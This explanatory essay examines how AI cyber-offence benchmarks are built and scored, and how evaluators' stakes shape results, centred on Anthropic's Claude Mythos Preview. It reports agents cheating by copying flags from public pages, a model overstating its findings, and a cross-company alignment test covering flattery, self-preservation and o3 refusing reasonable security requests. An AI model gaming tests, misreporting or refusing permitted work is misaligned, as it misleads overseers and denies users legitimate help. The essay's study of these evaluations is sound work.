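# Who sets the benchmark for AI hacking ability when the evaluator is also a competitor

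## How cyber-offence tests work, and where an evaluator's interests can enter

An AI model that can write software can also, to some extent, find flaws in software and use them to attack systems. Companies, universities and governments have spent the past few years building tests of this ability, known as cyber-offence capability. It covers finding software flaws, turning them into exploits (working methods of making a system do what its owner did not intend) and moving through a computer network. The tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do at its best rather than what it does in ordinary use.

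Test results now affect which models are released, who may use them, which company's product looks strongest and how governments rank rival countries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release in 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons.

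Many of the parties that write, run, pay for or interpret the tests gain or lose by the outcome. They have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, commercial, personal or national stake that could sway their choices. A cyber score depends on many technical decisions, most of which could reasonably go either way, so a tester who prefers one result can make each decision in good faith and still reach a very different score from a neutral tester's.

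### The kinds of test

The most common kind of cyber-offence test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. The format comes from human hacking competitions. NYU CTF Bench reuses puzzles from competitions held from 2017 to 2023, and Cybench consists of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Grading leaves little room for dispute, since the model either submits the right string or does not.

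In exploit-development tasks, the tester gives the model real software with a real flaw, often along with an input that makes the software misbehave, and asks for a working exploit. ExploitBench, a university benchmark with commercial partners, and ExploitGym, discussed below, are tests of this kind.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must complete a long chain of attack steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester that relies on developers for access, has a range that simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Ranges test planning and persistence as much as technical skill.

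Whether an evaluator runs or reports individual tasks or multi-stage scenarios can by itself determine how capable a model appears. Irregular, a private company that writes security tests for AI developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed strongly on individual tasks but completed none of the company's multi-stage scenarios, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

### One score, from task to published number

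Wang, Schiller and colleagues reported in *ExploitGym* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had built working exploits for 157 of 898 real flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Their results for all seven models are below. "Userspace" means ordinary application programs, "browser" means the engine that runs web-page code in Chromium browsers, and "kernel" means the core of the Linux operating system.

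| Model | Harness | Total (of 898) | Userspace (520) | Browser (185) | Kernel (193) | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 102.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 103.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 75.6 |
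| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 118.0 |

The choice of tasks can change which company leads. Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel flaws to its 12, so a benchmark of kernel flaws alone would have put OpenAI ahead by almost two to one. Nothing suggests that the researchers picked the mix to favour anyone; they took flaws from public archives and kept those they could reproduce. For some userspace tasks that lacked a triggering input, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to write one and then checked it by hand. This is a small matter, but it means that a product of one of the competing companies helped create the test. The headline counts come from runs with standard software defences switched off. With the defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

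The harness is the software around the model in a test: its tools, prompts, memory and stopping rules. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models each ran in their own maker's harness, while GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's. The table therefore ranks pairs of model and harness, and a reader cannot separate the effect of one from the other. The harness can change a score a lot. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) recalled that the published score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of puzzles called InterCode-CTF was at most 40%, and that their colleagues reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work on the set-up. Testers call this work elicitation because it tries to bring out the most a model can do.

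Then the tester must decide how long the model may work. Wang and colleagues set a limit of two hours. Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes per task, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit, and a longer limit might well have widened its lead. More often, testers set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

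Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit, showed how much the token cap matters. It used a method from METR, another research non-profit, that fits a curve to a model's success rate against the time each task takes a skilled human. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lyptus worked with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and measured GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

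The bigger budget clearly raised the estimate, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, indicates that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed, so the model got a second chance at those tasks as well as a bigger budget. It also puts the longest task in the pool at 6.8 human hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is extrapolated beyond anything the model attempted.

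Two versions of the Lyptus study give another measure of how much method affects results. Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, ran the first version in June 2025 and estimated the best models' time horizon at six minutes. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed the use of single attempts among the study's limitations. Extending the later study's trend (a doubling every 5.7 months) backwards from 3.1 hours gives a little over an hour for the best models of June 2025. This rough extrapolation from a fitted line puts the two versions' results about ten times apart for models of the same generation.

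AISI has found the same dependence on its own unpublished tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so that success follows roughly

S(T) = a + b · log₂(T),

where T is the token budget, b the gain per doubling and a a constant. AISI offers the illustration of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. On the formula, that model would score about 17% at 10 million. Three honest laboratories could publish 5%, 17% and 30% for one model and each be right about its own test. Money comes into it too: an attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average, and a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several repeats of each.

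Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how they are counted. Some testers average over attempts, while others count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which better resembles an attacker who can keep trying after a failure. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, scored Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.40 out of 1 on one class of task with a single attempt and at 0.96 with ten.

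Public versions of the leading models refuse or filter many hacking requests, so a tester must also choose whether to measure the model with or without those safeguards. Wang and colleagues tested with safeguards disabled, under the developers' trusted-access programmes, and obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic. No outsider can test a closed model this way unless the developer agrees. Even then, some results are hard to explain. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer flaws than the older Opus 4.6 and worked for an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. This could be because it still tended to refuse or because it gave up early.

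Grading is often harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues required the flag, and their software generated a new one for each target. A second AI agent then read the record of the attempt to check that the model had used the intended flaw and not a shortcut or a known public exploit. People must decide where to draw the line between a clever solution and an illegitimate one.

Finally, evaluators choose which results to publish and which models to include in comparisons. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, its chart for CyberGym, a benchmark on reproducing known flaws, showed the new model at 81.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 73.1%. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* pointed out that the chart left out Mythos Preview, which had scored 83%. The omission may have an innocent explanation, since Mythos Preview was not on general release, but it made GPT-5.5-Cyber appear to have the highest score. Academic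 studies can also leave out details needed to compare results. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a review by Happe and Cito, who found that most studies of AI hacking prototypes publish little beyond success counts and that their test set-ups are too different to compare. AISI has asked evaluators to state their token, turn, cost and time limits, and notes that not all of them do.

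### Google re-scores Meta's benchmark

In the best-known case of these choices changing a verdict, one AI developer changed another's. In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) alongside its open-weight Llama 3 models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The benchmark generated small flawed programs at random, so that no model could have memorised them, and asked models to exploit them. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* reported that most models scored 0 on the tasks about buffer overflows (a common memory error). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher in the paper's chart, and Google's later table lists that figure as 0.05. The paper concluded that language models were not likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state.

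Two months later Glazunov and Brand re-ran the tasks. They objected that Meta had given the model the whole program and asked only for an answer, with no room to reason or to try something and correct it. Their own harness, Project Naptime, let the model browse the code, run scripts and inspect the program as it ran, and it automatically checked each solution. With this harness, GPT-4 Turbo now scored 1.00.

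Both publications support the reported jump from about 5% to 100%, but it came from two changes, a new harness and repeated attempts. Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's prompt and got 0.02 with one attempt and 0.12 with ten. With their own harness, they got 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten, so most of the gain came from the harness. Meta gave half marks for partial solutions, so the original 5% did not mean that the model solved one task in twenty. Every success Google obtained with Meta's prompt was partial. The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with twenty attempts.

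On the second class of tasks, "advanced memory corruption", Google's headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. While reading the results, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the generated programs had an unintended and much easier solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They published both scores, but Petrov and Volkov were still quoting 76% a year later.

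Google competes with Meta, so it had reason to welcome its finding that Meta's safety test had missed most of what models could do. But the top score went to OpenAI's model, not Google's, and Glazunov and Brand concluded that such tools still needed substantial progress to matter in a security researcher's daily work. Meta had an interest too, because a company about to give its models away has reason to be comfortable with a finding that models hack badly. There is no evidence that this influenced the test design, and Meta made correction possible by publishing the code under an open licence. Google did not re-test any of Meta's own models, however, because it used only models with proven skill at using tools.

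CyberSecEval 2 did not last as a measure of leading models. Once the score on one class of tasks reached 1.00, those tasks could no longer measure improvement. The benchmark is not among the seven listed in the summary of Lyptus's study or the eleven that Wang and colleagues compare with their own, and Petrov and Volkov cite it as an example of a test that underestimated AI.

Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, concluded that no single team should be trusted to find the limit of a model's ability. In March 2025 they opened a human hacking competition to AI teams and offered $7,500 in prizes. They set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half of the 20 puzzles, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best finished in the top 5% of 403 registered teams (or the top 13% of those that solved anything). One entrant had spent about 500 hours on his team's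 agent and another had spent 17, and both agents solved 19. In a larger competition the same month, with 8,129 human teams, the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 tasks. Palisade's best solved 5, which would have been the published result if Palisade had been the only evaluator. Palisade's harness could not properly interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the tasks required.

Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools to take part, expecting them to enjoy the publicity. None accepted, though one they had not invited volunteered.

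### Tests wear out, and the cure has a price

A test is saturated when the best models solve almost all of it, so it no longer separates them. In cyber this happens fast. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index on evaluations meant to stay hard for years that are "saturated in months". She also quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who calls public cyber tests "useless" because his agents beat all of them within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells the alternative, but AISI, a government body, describes the same problem. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap they succeed too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos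 Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI admits that the cap, which keeps results comparable over time, understates what models can do.

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, instead inflates scores. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran AI agents on the old NYU puzzles and on five live competitions with unseen puzzles. The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. The new puzzles may have been harder, but when the researchers told two of the models in the prompt not to rely on prior knowledge of the puzzle, success on the old set fell from 13.6% to 9.7%.

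Lee and colleagues treat looking up the answer during the test as a separate problem. When they gave one agent web search, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 instances of cheating in the logs, 63 of which consisted of copying the flag from a public page or package.

*AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography puzzles with official solutions online than on 65 without them. This is some evidence that published solutions don't inflate scores, but a solution can be online without being in a model's memory, and perhaps people write up the harder puzzles more often. More recent work outside cyber suggests that benchmark leakage is a growing problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits in which an agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did.

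The obvious remedy is a private test set, which AISI and Irregular both use. Secrecy keeps the tasks fresh, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. In the Naptime episode, Google found the accidental shortcut in Meta's tasks because it could read them. If one of AISI's private tasks has a similar fault, only the people who wrote it and those they choose to show it to can discover it.

Outsiders can check public tasks, but models can also train on them. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, reported that AI agents had built more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, and he released the code so that others could repeat the experiment. The next generation of models may well train on that code. Live competitions avoid part of this problem because outsiders write the puzzles and everyone can inspect them afterwards. But each competition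 happens only once, so a model released in autumn cannot enter one that its rival entered in spring.

### Which way an interest pushes

A developer with security products to sell wants a high score. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI offers approved defenders models trained specially for security work, and for such a product an exploit test result is close to a specification. A high score can also make a company look important. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts how sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating when it held back Mythos Preview as too dangerous. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par on a range of cyber benchmarks.

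The same developer may want a low score when a high one would trigger precautions under its own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties precautions to a model's abilities, has a "High" level that Irregular describes as a conservative deployment posture. AISI warns that a rise like the one in its example, from 5% to 30%, could move a model across a threshold. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could do so by spending little on testing.

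An evaluator testing a competitor's model may want it to look weak, so that customers leave, or dangerous, so that regulators restrict it. Governments that test foreign models face both temptations. Making a model look dangerous is easier, because most of these tests measure only attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that capture-the-flag scores omit what the same models do for defenders. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, add that a capability score is only one part of a risk estimate, which also depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool and how much harm would follow.

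Outside evaluators also have financial interests. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees needs repeat business, while one that depends on grants has some reason to find danger. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters credits two grants with leading to the formation of Lyptus. That incentive is no reason to doubt his numbers, which come with public data.

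The pressure to deflate a score is easier to act on than the pressure to inflate one. Inflating a flag count takes leaked answers, easy tasks or a faulty grader, and an outsider with access to the records can find all of those. Deflating one takes only a mediocre harness or a small budget, and the result looks the same as an incapable model's. A tester can produce a favourable ranking without reporting a false number, by tuning the harness for one model and running the others untuned. When a score is low, it is therefore usually worth checking first whether the tester's setup held it down.

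Five questions bring out where an interest could have entered a particular test:

1. Who wrote the tasks? The author decides which skills count, and may know in advance which models have them.
2. Who ran them? The harness, the budget and the number of attempts are usually in this party's hands, and with a closed model so is the access to a version without safeguards.
3. Who paid, in money, computing time or early access to models?
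4. Who decides what to publish, including the comparison models, the limits on the test and the results that nobody liked?
5. Who can repeat the test? Google could repeat Meta's. For Mythos Preview on ExploitGym the tasks come in reproducible packages, but the model with its safeguards off does not.

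## Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic had built the model, written or chosen most of the tests, run them and picked which results to publish. It also decided who could use the model, and therefore who could check the results.

### The search for unknown flaws

Anthropic's main evidence was a hunt for bugs in real software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had mostly saturated the company's usual benchmarks. They also wanted to rule out contamination. When they asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore had it look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, because a model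 can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection, started Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, they had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one, then gave each copy a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Finally, another copy of Mythos Preview read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

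A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, and software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Publishing the rest would have helped attackers, so readers had to rely on a sample. Professional contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these reviews that the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. That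 extrapolation is shaky because Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to its reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

The team also focused on memory errors, partly because automatic tools can confirm them and partly because its researchers knew them well. This is a good way to avoid false claims, but it leaves the model's skill with other kinds of flaws less clear.

Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were "difficult to verify". Instead of the details, they published 15 cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Anyone who later receives a file can recompute its hash to confirm that it is the same file. Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A published hash shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not how good its contents are. Carlini and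 colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files could be empty. The 15 hashes also cover very few of the thousands of flaws.

Any competent security researcher could check some of the claims from the start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had already patched its three example flaws, which were in OpenBSD, the video library FFmpeg and the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues said they did not consider the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

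### Scores against older Claude models

In the most widely cited result, Mythos Preview turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

That figure counts successful attempts, which relied on very few distinct flaws. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic described 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes found by Opus 4.6. Almost every successful run used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models, and overall it exploited four distinct bugs to Opus 4.6's one. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview writes exploits far more reliably than its predecessor, but the difference in distinct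 bugs exploited, four against one, is less dramatic than 181 against two.

Another in-house test gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. It graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's execution. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6, which caused around 250 to 275. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third step. Outside evidence supports the gain in taking control of programs much better than the gain in crashing them.

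On the public benchmark Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other five puzzles, citing infrastructure constraints. It also warned that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models, and that these results might not match earlier ones because it had found grading errors that marked correct answers as wrong.

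Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, omitted these qualifications when telling a US congressional subcommittee in June that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench. The system card pages cited for this claim report results on the 35-task subset. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

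On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. A later Anthropic system card raised the Opus 4.6 figure to 74%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. This cut the gap from 16 points to nine without any change in Mythos Preview. There is no sign of bad faith, since Anthropic published the correction itself. But under-measuring an old model makes the new one look like a bigger advance, and in April only Anthropic could re-run the test on both.

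### The May benchmarks

Six weeks after the launch, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure the model properly in April. They now reported on three: ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both led by university researchers, and SCONE-bench, which Anthropic had developed with its own fellows and the research training programme MATS.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all three benchmarks. The model came out far ahead on ExploitBench, and Anthropic gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. On ExploitGym, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by exploiting the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. When they also counted attempts that captured the flag by another route, the totals were 226 and 36. The ratio between the two models was therefore about ten to one on the strict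 count and six to one on the looser one.

SCONE-bench asks a model to find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The model works in a local simulation and is scored on how much simulated money it takes. The updated version used 12 contracts whose exploits became known after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data, which is a sound defence against contamination. Each model had eight tries, of which the best counted. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model.

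Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview outperformed all other evaluated models on all three benchmarks. On SCONE-bench, however, the other models were all Anthropic's own. With only 12 contracts, one or two valuable ones can determine the size of the gap. Anthropic released the harness and the data, so anyone could test competitors' models.

### Who could check

Outsiders can inspect Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench and run them on any model they can access, but they could not reproduce the Mythos Preview scores without Anthropic's permission. Epoch AI describes the test on open-source programs as closed-source, so for that test outsiders lack access to the benchmark as well as the model.

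Anthropic gave out access mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Its 12 launch members included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's announcement mentions over 40 more organisations, which would bring the total above 50, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* puts it at around 40, including the 12. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

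Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview to secure their own systems, and Epoch AI collected the impressions that several of them published. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These testimonials come from companies working with the seller and, unlike a benchmark, don't include a fixed budget or an older model's results on the same job.

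Epoch AI found that published high and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase could reflect a better model, or the credits that paid for much more searching. Results were weaker on curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools.

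Even the testers Anthropic invited did not always get the same model as its customers. The system card describes testing of an "early snapshot" by unnamed outside partners. Epoch AI found that this early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and that the version released to Glasswing members was much stronger. For a while, people who cited outside tests and people who cited Anthropic were discussing different models with the same name.

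Access widened slowly, and safety was not the only influence. Axios relayed a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations, on national security grounds. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, with filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic noted that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so an outsider who tests it without special permission is largely measuring the older model. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

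### XBOW's test

XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems to find weaknesses), was one of the few outsiders to publish detailed measurements. Anthropic invited it to assess the model before launch. Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Mythos for Offensive Security* on 12 May that XBOW could "finally share" its findings, which suggests it had not been free to publish earlier.

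XBOW tested Mythos Preview with ten of its experts and its own benchmark, in which its agents try to exploit known flaws in open-source web applications frozen at the vulnerable version. The model has 80 actions per case, and the system passes only if it proves that it can exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the application's source code.

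The lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller, and its apparent size depends on the choice of chart. Ziegler preferred to plot odds (successes divided by failures) under a budget of output tokens instead of actions. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reads the chart as showing odds of nearly 11 for Mythos Preview and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which looks like a rout. Converted back with

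success rate = odds / (1 + odds),

these are about 92% and 88%. Both presentations are honest. At this level a few points do mean noticeably fewer missed flaws, but a reader who saw only the odds would probably imagine a much wider gap.

Ziegler also reported less favorable results. Mythos Preview tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When XBOW asked whether given scripts were safe to run against a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, against 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and XBOW did not find it the best choice on its benchmarks after adjusting for cost. Ziegler concluded that a customer would often do better to let GPT-5.5 work for longer.

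XBOW has its own stake in these conclusions. Its agents run on other companies' models, so it benefits from stronger models and from good relations with Anthropic. It also needs customers to believe that a model alone is not enough. One of its main findings was that access to a live website mattered more than access to source code, even when the flaw was visible in the code. Ziegler called this "the XBOW value proposition" and closed with an invitation to book a demo. The finding may well be true, but nobody else can test it because the tasks are private. Epoch AI included XBOW's results in its index but could not confirm any further details with the company.

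The Decoder described XBOW's test as independent. XBOW chose its own tasks and published unflattering results, which is an improvement on Anthropic grading itself, but Anthropic still picked the tester and controlled the model.

### Six to 18 months

At the launch, Anthropic expected its rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model that could hack as well, according to Axios. The estimate was in doubt from the first day, 7 April, when Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. Three days later Fortune (2026) gave the model's internal name, "Spud", which turned out to be GPT-5.5. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step simulated corporate attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos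 Preview.

On that evidence the estimate was badly wrong. But AISI's comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, and the released version did considerably better when AISI tested it in May. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed the released version around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. It placed GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. If the trend held, typical leading models would match Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. The lower end of Anthropic's range is defensible for models of equal strength, but 18 months looks too long by either measure.

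The less demanding comparison is more relevant for most practical purposes, because governments and companies wanted to know how long defenders had before someone else could do roughly the same thing, and that turned out to be weeks. OpenAI, like Anthropic, limited the full capability to vetted users, which restored some of the time defenders had lost. Overestimating the lead also benefited Anthropic, because it made its model look unique and the head start it gave defenders look more valuable.

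### Marketing, and what withholding cost

The Decoder reported that some critics dismissed the restricted release as a publicity move. Having a model too dangerous to sell makes a company look impressive, and the public could not test the claim. ipress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, pointed out that the first verdicts came mostly from Anthropic and a few partners with early access. Anthropic's own staff described the model inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues called it a "watershed moment for security", but Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Fischer (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?*, that Mythos was not qualitatively different and was the culmination of a trend.

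However, companies don't usually advertise a product by withholding it from general sale. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Glasswing members after their credits ran out, and gave up revenue from the wider market. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that in October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the delay, which he put at four months, in defending the company's record. In April, the blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that a false claim would "quickly and obviously backfire" because Anthropic had shown real bugs and enlisted the largest technology and security firms.

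Anthropic probably gave up less revenue by restricting Mythos than it might seem. Bloomberg reported that the model was large and expensive to run, and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. A company short of computing power gives up less by holding back a costly model, because it can use that computing power to sell other products. Holding Mythos back also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their own systems on its outputs. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected the best models to stay private for a mixture of such reasons, including safety. Anthropic's stated reason may be true, but the restriction is poor evidence for it.

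thezvi's argument is better, because Anthropic's partners could see for themselves whether the model worked. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model, and how worried should we* concluded from outside evaluations that the danger was real but "more bounded than the company has implied". Epoch AI reached a more detailed verdict in June. It found a large advance in writing exploits, well beyond GPT-5.5, and no clear proof of a comparable advance in finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and Glasswing had paid for so much extra searching. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

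This also helps explain why Meserole could tell Congress that the new models were "on trend". His evidence was about general programming and finding flaws, while the jump Epoch AI reported was in exploiting them. There was reason for scepticism about exploitation too. In *How good is Mythos?*, the blogger pointestimate noted that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps of AISI's simulation in its best attempt, so finishing all 32 did not by itself imply a great leap.

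Epoch AI's verdict is the strongest outside support for Anthropic's claim, but it is less independent than it looks. Epoch attributes much of the jump to four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on the first three, and AISI ran it on the fourth. University researchers wrote the tasks for two of the tests Anthropic ran and verified the transcripts for one, which makes serious error or exaggeration unlikely.

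## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on its closest competitor's models. They published parallel reports on 27 August. In 2026 they discussed a contract to repeat the tests, but that deal seems to have lapsed.

### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: the general-purpose GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. All the models were already on sale, and both companies used the public API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models to avoid interrupting the other's tests. The companies also exchanged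 results before publishing, to catch misunderstandings.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both studying alignment, roughly whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results. Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, leaked evidence of wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals invented the scenarios and played the user, and Opus 4 then scored the conversations. The conversations did not identify the model being tested unless that model gave its name.

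Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, and every model except o3 had some trouble with flattery. However, o3 refused reasonable requests most often, in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. These refusals were most common in fields like cybersecurity. In one simulation, o3 played a security assistant at OpenAI and refused to review a requirements document.

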